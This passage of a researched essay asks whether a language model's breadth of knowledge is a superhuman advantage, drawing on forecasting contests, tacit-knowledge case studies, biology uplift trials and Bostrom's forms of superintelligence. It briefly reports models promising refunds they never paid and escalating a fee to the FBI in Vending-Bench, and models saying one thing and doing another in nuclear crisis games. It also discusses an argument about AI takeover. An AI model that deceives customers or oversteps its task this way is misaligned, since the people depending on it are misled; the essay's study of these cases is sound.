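| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
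| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The points are calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did (for example, 61 per cent instead of 50). A lead of 0.26 points means about a quarter of 1 per cent more, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.94).

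The best human forecasters may still be slightly ahead of the best individual bots. Wilson reports that when everyone competed individually in the summer, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus found that professionals beat the bots on 64 per cent of the questions in the spring, but that the bots' winning margins were often larger.

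The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. In spring 2026 people finished first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won for the first time in September. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal.

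A plain language model is not yet at this level. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a simple prompt and a news service, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup. Most entrants answered only a few questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd.

### What produces the gains?

In 2024, GPT-4 had much wider knowledge than any professional forecaster, yet professionals easily beat the forecasting bots of that time. Breadth alone can't have been enough, so something else must explain much of the bots' improvement since then.

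News may account for some of the system's accuracy. Halawi and colleagues removed parts of their forecasting system to see how much each contributed. GPT-4 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.21 without news or fine-tuning. Adding retrieved articles brought it to 0.19, and fine-tuning brought it to 0.18. The 0.21 is the closest of these to a measure of stored knowledge, and it isn't much better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent. Some of that advantage may have come from leaning towards "no", since most of the things people ask about don't happen.

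Reasoning also seems to help. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2 at its ordinary setting and 8.9 when it reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.2 went from 6.5 to 8.6. Each pair had the same weights and the same source of news, so neither stored knowledge nor retrieval explains the difference. (The margins of error overlap, however, and the much older o3 scored 8.5, almost as much as GPT-5.2 did with extra reasoning.)

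Averaging several forecasts removes some random errors. The best bot of the spring scored −4.5 alone against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Bigger teams did worse because the extra bots were weaker. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, although the top ten nearly tied with them.

The best systems combine all of these. Cassi's software splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results by date and relevance, and gives them to several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised systems like this one, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that such software is equivalent to about nine months of progress. By either estimate, a couple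 of years of improvement in the underlying model matters more than the software.

Surveys of the bots' developers give weaker evidence. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others, and that most winners averaged several forecasts and then adjusted the result. But developers who add a second source probably also take more care over everything else, so the extra sources may not be why their bots won.

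Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes most of the gains to speed. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people use subjective judgement partly because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can instead research a base rate for almost every part of a forecast, and does in half an hour what would take him a week.

One of de Neufville's examples does involve breadth. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, a language few professional forecasters can read. Another example, checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, mostly takes patience. He also says that AI systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, which would be surprising if their great strength were combining fields.

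Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle how much breadth contributes to forecasting. Researchers would give the same news articles to two models that reason equally well, one of which knows far fewer subjects. The small "cognitive core" that Karpathy wants would be ideal as the narrower model. If it forecast as well as the broader one, stored breadth would hardly matter to forecasting once a system can search.

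### How leaked answers inflate a test

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often backtest a forecaster, which means testing it on questions whose answers are already known. The forecaster is supposed to use only what people knew when the question was first asked, but the answer can leak. It may be in the model's training data, or a search limited to old articles may return a page that has since been updated. Daniel Paleka and colleagues described such problems in 2025, including a subtler one in which the choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a backtest in 2026 asks whether a certain president will resign before 2030, and includes only questions that have been settled, the answer has to be yes unless the president has died.

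A leaked question scores about 0, because a system with access to the answer can give it a probability of nearly 100%. If only one question in six had leaked, the score of Halawi's system would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.15, and the system would have seemed to match the human crowd without forecasting any better. Halawi and colleagues guarded against this by using questions from after the models' training and restricting the news by date. The live contests at Metaculus are stronger evidence because they avoid the problem entirely.

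### Predicting the results of experiments

A model that has read widely might also be able to predict what an experiment will find. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this in neuroscience with BrainBench (2024). They altered the results in summaries of recent papers, leaving the background and methods unchanged, then asked language models and neuroscientists which of the two versions was real. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

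The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they were evidently using the background and methods too. But they only had to choose between two finished summaries, and a researcher deciding whether to run an experiment has no such pair to compare. A careless alteration might also make a summary sound wrong even to someone who knew little about the brain.

Doing well on BrainBench also doesn't require breadth. Luo and colleagues later trained a tiny model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on neuroscience papers alone, and it did about as well as the human experts. It can't have learned any law or economic history from those papers, but like the large models, it was trained on far more neuroscience than any neuroscientist has read.

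In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of social science experiments. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with more than 100,000 participants in total. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and researchers measure how much it changes their opinions. GPT-4 estimated how people with various backgrounds would respond. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were more accurate than the predictions of ordinary Americans. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained, so it wasn't repeating results from its training data.

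A high correlation shows that GPT-4 could predict which effects would be bigger, but not that it got their sizes right. The correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were double the true effect. GPT-4's predictions were too large on the whole. It also did much worse on very large studies that compared many ways of changing people's behaviour.

Later studies partly confirm this. Steffen Lippert and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a large experiment about how people judge others who show emotion. Its predictions correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average prediction of 119 experts. Ziyan Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced about three-quarters of the main effects. But GPT-4 also produced an effect in about 70 per cent of the cases where the original researchers had found none, so a scientist who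 used it to choose experiments would too often expect an idea to work.

Wide knowledge wasn't enough to predict results in AI research. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas and asked which had done better in tests. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even when it could retrieve relevant papers. A model they trained on past pairs was right 77 per cent of the time. On a smaller set, the trained model was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for human experts. Both models had been trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, and the difference came from further training on this particular kind of prediction.

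### From forecasts to strategy

In the rice example, a country that imports most of its rice might learn that its main supplier has an 80 per cent chance of banning exports. Whether it should buy a year's supply now depends on whether its government cares more about the budget or about the risk of riots. Better forecasting would not settle that choice. Buying a lot at once would also push up the price, which might itself provoke the ban. Other importers would notice and start buying too. If the rains then recovered, the government would have to decide whether to sell.

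A strategist needs goals, a model of how opponents will respond, and the ability to change the plan as events unfold. De Neufville makes part of this point when he says that a single probability is hard to act on. Decision-makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

This requires conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

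Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. If governments that stockpile rice usually suffer shortages soon afterwards, the reason may be that they saw the shortages coming. To find out whether stockpiling causes shortages, you would have to compare countries that were alike in every other respect. An AI could forecast hundreds of combinations of circumstances and compare them, which would take people far too long. Alexander knows of no study of how well that works. The institute is testing the idea on a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

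Historical parallels are also a poor guide when something new happens. For example, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Knowing more history would not have helped much, since the main lesson from it was that these problems stay unsolved for decades.

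The most direct evidence on strategy comes from simulations. In a study published in early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model had to assess the situation, predict its opponent's next move, and choose what to announce and what to do. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes announced one thing and did another. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

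The models evidently knew a lot about deterrence, but it is hard to say whether they played well, because they played only one another and there was no human score to compare theirs with. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in many particular decisions. We can't tell from this who was right, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended.

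A business simulation has a clearer measure of success. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, published in 2025, the best model made more money on average than the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, including one in which the model treated the business as closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

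In a harder version of the vending machine test, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a year. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, partly by promising refunds that it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000. Running a vending machine takes very little specialist knowledge, which the models already had. They lost money when they forgot what they had ordered or accepted a bad price, so a higher score probably reflects better planning and memory rather than broader knowledge.

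Negotiation experiments have a similar limitation. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a contest in which entrants from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Friendly negotiators reached more deals, while dominant ones tended to take a larger share of the value in the deals they reached. Because entrants submitted only instructions, the contest shows that a negotiator's manner matters but doesn't measure the effect of its knowledge.

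In a field experiment, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. A control group received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The stronger owners seem to have been better at choosing which suggestions to follow, perhaps because they knew more about their own customers, information GPT-4 had no access to.

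## What useful knowledge is missing from text?

Every organisation depends partly on knowledge that a model would lack even if it had memorised every published page, such as the Kenyan business owners' understanding of their customers. Useful knowledge can be missing from public text for four reasons, which a small dairy that makes hard cheese can illustrate.

A cheesemaker can nearly always tell when to cut the curd by pressing it with her fingers, but no apprentice could do it from her description. Skill or judgement that its holder can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi was partly defending scientists against state control. If research depends on knowledge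 that only researchers have, officials can't plan it.

The cheesemaker also knows that one of her farmers moved his cows to a new pasture on Monday, so this week's milk will be richer. This is local knowledge, which concerns a particular time, place or organisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no government could plan an economy well, because the local knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. Local facts are often easy to put into words, but people rarely write them down because hardly anyone else wants them and they soon go out of date.

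The company that sells the dairy its bacterial cultures has a file on every batch that went wrong at other dairies. The file is text, but it is confidential, so AI developers can't train a model on it.

No document, public or secret, records whether a new culture will turn cheese bitter after two years in the cellar, because nobody has aged cheese made with it for that long.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

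In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was cheap enough for a university department, and someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America, for *The TEA Set* (1974). Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them.

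This is the classic evidence for tacit knowledge in science, but the interviews also show other reasons why the papers weren't enough. The Canadians had kept the laser secret for two years, and one of them said a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The builders also didn't fully understand their own devices. One told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how they worked. Another laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought unimportant, so nobody would have mentioned it in a paper or on the telephone.

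Advice from experts could even make things worse. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be cut very precisely. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly. Collins thought that sharing this news would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The news would have fitted in one sentence, so this part of the problem was never tacit in the strict sense.

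In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) draws a similar lesson from a later case, in which physicists struggled to repeat measurements of sapphire that a Russian group had made 20 years earlier. He suggests that a small addition to experimental reports could make results easier to reproduce.

Papers still leave a lot out. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Eleven of the papers left open at least one choice that the agents needed to make. The researchers also examined in detail a further paper that measured how widely a group of old stars spreads around the centre of the Milky Way. Three choices were unclear, which left 12 combinations of reasonable options. The agents tried them all and got answers from about 7,000 to 11,500 light years. Only one combination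 gave the published figure of about 8,800.

The deciding detail was a small correction to a satellite's distance measurements. The agents had read about it in the paper but didn't realise it mattered for this calculation until the 12 results made its effect obvious. Wang and colleagues think an experienced astronomer might have made the connection by intuition, but they didn't test any astronomers.

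### Copying a bomb

Nuclear weapons are a tougher test, because spies have sometimes obtained very detailed designs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American atomic bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists then tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project.

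The delay is an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, since the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war. Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these couldn't replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience. Dennis adds that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its staff could read everything the first had written down, but their first two tests still failed, partly because they were trying completely new designs.

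MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If the last experienced designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to relearn much of their skill by trial and error. A language model trained on the surviving documents would presumably have the same problem.

A passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words. The "perhaps" matters because tacit knowledge can stop being a barrier. Getting PCR, a method of copying DNA, to work once took a technician with "golden hands", as Dennis describes, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Similarly, two or three firms were selling versions of the TEA laser within a few years. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has also partly eroded such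 barriers in the life sciences.

Some tasks never depended much on tacit skill. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how America's second nuclear weapons laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them only unclassified information. They produced a design, although they didn't have to build it. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves warn that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis seems about right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it.

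### Lee's argument about scattered knowledge

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argues that missing knowledge will limit what any single AI can do. In chess, the rules are simple and both players can see everything, so more computing power can always produce a stronger player. Lee thinks most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge. A physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks would learn little from another 180, and Lee suspects that AI will level off near human ability on many tasks for the same reason. To get further, somebody has to try things out, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament.

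Lee then applies Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to AI. He argues that rocket companies know the most about rockets and chip companies about chips, so each will make, or help make, the best AI for its own field. Armies and weapons manufacturers won't share what they know with a rogue AI. He therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, none able to take over the world.

Parts of Lee's argument are now outdated. He is right that knowing French literature won't help an AI design rockets, but one model can now know a great deal about both. AI has also gone well past the human frontier in mathematics, but his argument was always weakest there, because a proof needs no laboratory or confidential data. It is stronger for rocket engines, because companies usually keep their records of failed tests private, and a new engine still has to be tested on a stand.

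Lee raised the need for trial and error with Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could choose a design that works under a wide range of conditions, much as a Lego brick clicks into place without careful measurement. The banister rail is a small example of a part that didn't need to be precise, though people only found that out by trying it.

### Learning a skill from its traces

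A model may be able to learn some tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) sets out a mathematical model with five ways an imitator could do better than the people it learned from. Two are averaging out errors and learning from specialists, as in the experiments with chess and invented facts. Another is learning tacit knowledge, which could let an AI beat even the best expert on a question.

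Suppose the cheesemaker has tasted 500 batches and scored each out of ten, and the dairy has logged the temperature of every vat. Her average score is highest for batches made at 32°C, but if someone asks her for the best temperature, she might say 34°C, because she believes what her teacher told her. A model trained on the records learns how her scores vary with temperature, so it can recommend 32°C and give better advice than she would.

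The method needs a record of both the circumstances and the cheesemaker's judgement. Nobody has recorded how the curd felt each time she decided to cut it, so a model has no data to learn from unless the dairy installs a sensor.

Cunningham's best real example is a model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. But Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

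A recent experiment is more convincing. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 online conversations in which a young pupil had made a mistake in mathematics, with replies from novice and expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Earlier researchers had drawn up a similar list from four expert tutors' own explanations in interviews.

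Cho and colleagues then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Those with no guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale, and those with the list from the interviews 0.43 below. Those with the list GPT-4o made from tutoring conversations did about as well as the experts. People given a list that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than those with the list from the interviews. The gain therefore came from the records of what tutors did, since the model's general knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

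The skill was modest. Most of the gain was in how caring the replies were, and they weren't significantly more useful. The replies were probably more caring because GPT-4o's list told people to acknowledge the pupil's effort first. GPT-4o also did the marking. The tutors had worked entirely in writing, so the records included everything they did, unlike records of a surgeon's or cheesemaker's work.

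Collins has since argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals. In Taber's summary, Collins uses this to explain why humans, unlike machines, can act in ways that depend on understanding a social situation. Language models are a problem for that view, since they have evidently gained a good deal of social understanding from what people write to one another.

### Handing over private records

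Many organisations give a model some of their private knowledge because they want its help, although Lee expected them to keep it to themselves. AAMC's *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner* describes researchers whose custom-built agents search their laboratory's past experiments to help design new ones. Such an agent can use both the published literature and records that no outsider has seen.

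An agent can retrieve private documents, but this doesn't combine private knowledge in a single model. The retrieved documents don't change the model's weights, so a rival laboratory using the same model learns nothing from them. A developer could train on its customers' documents if they agreed, but a company whose profits depend on a secret has good reason to refuse.

Access to the records may also not be enough. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, a test from the start-up Gamow Labs, gave five agents unpublished records from drug discovery and genomics. Each of the 20 tasks stopped at a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but met only about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they did have the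 relevant knowledge, so they seem to have lacked the judgement to use it. (The criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, so an agent with a different but equally good plan would have lost marks.)

### Tests of practical laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers what a scientist should do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. People often learn this from colleagues instead of from papers. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full set, 172 of which include an image.

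When Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. An answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement in a list and no false ones, which partly explains the low scores. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on 350 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40 per cent.

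One of the researchers said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that until then it had been unclear whether models could give detailed practical help as well as academic information. The results suggest that much supposedly unwritten laboratory knowledge is written down somewhere, or that models can work it out from what is. But a question with a written answer can only test knowledge that someone has put into words. The questions also come from experts, who know which details of a failure to mention, whereas a beginner may not.

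*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five practical laboratory tasks. They received safety training but no technical help from staff. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

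Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Sixty-nine per cent of people with models succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

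So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. Its result still makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems solved on a screen.

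In one of the tasks, the models' bad advice was a large part of the problem, so a lack of tacit skill, which a chatbot can't supply, doesn't explain the whole difference. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had used the wrong materials. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 successes out of 29 is 41 per cent. The others might not have done as well with the right plan, because people who choose correctly may also be better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a bigger benefit.

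More than half of the group without models taught themselves to grow cells, a skill experts had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show a movement that its maker would struggle to describe, so knowledge that is missing from text may still be publicly available.

Britain's AI Security Institute is more confident that models help. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's studies found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. But those novices may not have needed the model, since some of Active Site's participants succeeded with only the internet.

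### Which gaps could more text close?

More text would help most where people know something and could write it down but haven't. Scientists could publish the details that papers omit and the experiments that failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on published figures may miss. A model trained mostly on successful experiments has less chance to learn what failed ones look like. Records of experts' decisions would also help if they included what the expert saw.

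Physical skill has to be recorded in other forms, such as video or sensor readings, and a person or machine still has to do the work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Machines may make some skills unnecessary, as they did with PCR.

Local facts change too quickly for training to be much use. A model that learned about Monday's milk would be out of date by the time its developer released it, so the dairy needs instruments and a way to pass their readings to the model. For confidential files, the obstacle is permission. A much more intelligent model might guess some of what they contain, but it couldn't be sure without seeing them or repeating the work that produced them.

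Discovering new facts usually requires experiments. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes laboratories where AI-controlled robots do some of this work. Robots like these could have tested many of Edison's 1,600 materials at once. They could also start a thousand cheeses on the same day, each with a different new culture, but the cheeses would still take two years to age. A good theory might let a model predict the taste from the chemistry after two months, but someone would first have to check the predictions against cheese aged for the full two years.

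## Is breadth a fourth form of superhuman advantage?

Even with these gaps, a leading model knows about far more subjects than any person. Breadth isn't one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), but it is related to the ten advantages of digital minds that AI Impacts reproduces from his book. Five are in hardware: faster components, faster communication between them, more of them, more storage, and better reliability and sensors. The other five are in software. Programmers can edit a digital mind, copy it, give every copy the same goals, let the copies share memories, and add specialised modules like the ones people have for vision.

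Storage and memory sharing matter most for breadth. Bostrom expects a machine to store much more than a brain can and to retrieve it faster. He adds that people may never fill their long-term memory, because they take in information so slowly. With memory sharing, a billion copies of a program could pool their databases every hour, and each would then know whatever any of them had learned.

Neither storage capacity nor memory sharing is quite the same as breadth. An empty hard disk has plenty of storage but no knowledge, and a billion copies that all work as accountants could share memories without learning any medicine. The ten advantages are reasons why a digital mind might become superintelligent, and the three forms are what it might become. A mind gains breadth by reading a lot and storing what it reads, so breadth may already be part of one of the forms.

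### A very fast reader

Perhaps breadth is just a product of speed, since a fast enough mind could read everything. Suppose a model has learned from 10 trillion words, which is plausible for a leading one. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read them. A mind 10,000 times as fast, like the one in Bostrom's example, would need under eight years. Bostrom also notes that microprocessors run about ten million times as fast as neurons, and a mind faster by that factor would need less than three days.

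A mind running at 10,000 times human speed might not even have to read in advance, because it could read a 200,000-word textbook in about five seconds. Someone who asked it about contract law might never notice that it had learned the subject only after hearing the question.

But reading something doesn't guarantee remembering it. Landauer estimated that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime, and nobody knows whether a human brain could hold a thousand times as much. A sped-up brain might forget the chemistry it had learned by the time it finished studying law, so it would need extra storage as well as speed.

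Speed also explains only how a mind could get its knowledge. If someone slowed a model down so that each answer took a week, it would still know just as much.

### Millions of writers in one set of weights

A model learns from text written by millions of people, so its breadth could be a kind of collective intelligence. This explains where the knowledge came from and how a model can outdo every person it learned from, as in the chess experiments.

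However, Bostrom's collective superintelligence is a system of many intellects that work on problems together, and these writers aren't working on the model's problems. Many of them are dead, and the model can't ask a chemist about a step she left out in 1950. A national library also holds the work of millions of writers, but it isn't a superintelligence, because it can't use its own books. An engineer who uses calculus also inherits knowledge from Newton and Leibniz, but she is still a single intellect.

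An argument in *Superintelligence 5* suggests that breadth doesn't belong under either speed or collective intelligence. Grace thinks that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it can do the parts of a task one after another and loses less to communication. The only exception she can think of is the varied knowledge of a group's members, which, as she says, isn't special to collectives. If she is right on both points, varied knowledge is left without a category. Speed doesn't supply it, and a mind doesn't have to be a collective to have it. (Grace doesn't draw this conclusion herself.)

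More copies of a model don't add breadth either, as long as they all have the same weights. They would if each copy learned a different job and the copies then shared their memories, which could even capture some of the local knowledge that is never written down. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, the software engineer Steve Newman doubts that this sharing would be easy. Accounting work and therapy work would change the same network in different directions, and combining the changes might not work. The copy that worked as an accountant would also have learned its clients' secrets, which the combined model shouldn't have.

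### Better informed, or better at thinking?

Quality superintelligence looks like a better fit for breadth. In Grace's summary, it can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but it isn't necessarily better or faster at those they can. No single person can recall the details of a thousand specialties, so a model that can do this seems to qualify.

Bostrom's own comparison is between people and chimpanzees, though, and chimpanzees lack more than facts. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of exchanges about how suddenly AI might improve. You could train chimpanzees to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but you couldn't explain to them that Paris is the capital of France.

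A modern doctor can cure many patients whom a good doctor from the year 1300 would lose, mainly because she knows more. With the right books and several years of teaching, the medieval doctor could probably catch up, while a chimpanzee never could. A model that surpasses a person only in knowledge has the same kind of advantage as the modern doctor, since a capable person could learn any one of its subjects in a few years.

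Larger working memory might improve the quality of thought directly. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room could grasp intuitively what people have to work out step by step. This advantage is distinct from breadth, because someone could master a thousand subjects and still hold only five items in mind at a time.

Whether knowing more makes a mind better depends partly on what "intelligence" means. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for using three different conceptions of intelligence without properly defining it. A popular definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from about 70 others, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a mind becomes more intelligent whenever it learns something that helps it achieve its goals.

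Psychologists often distinguish what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Raymond Cattell called the first crystallised intelligence and the second fluid intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that tests of AI should count only something like fluid intelligence.

He starts with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so anyone who plays well must be good at learning, and we can reasonably take their skill as a sign of intelligence. A machine may have got the same skill another way, because its designers can give it as much skill as they like by programming in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice.

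Chollet's extreme case is a program with a table of situations, each paired with the right action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action paired with it. With enough entries, it could beat anybody at any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike all of them, and adding entries would never make it better at handling such situations. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. His test, ARC, consists of visual puzzles that require only very basic concepts, so that stored knowledge helps as little as possible.

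On Chollet's view, a model's breadth is a product of intelligence, and he says such a product is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points to some support in ordinary usage, since we call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it.

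Even if Chollet is right about the word "intelligence", breadth can still be an advantage. Someone choosing a surgeon cares about what the surgeon can do now, and very little about how many operations it took to learn it.

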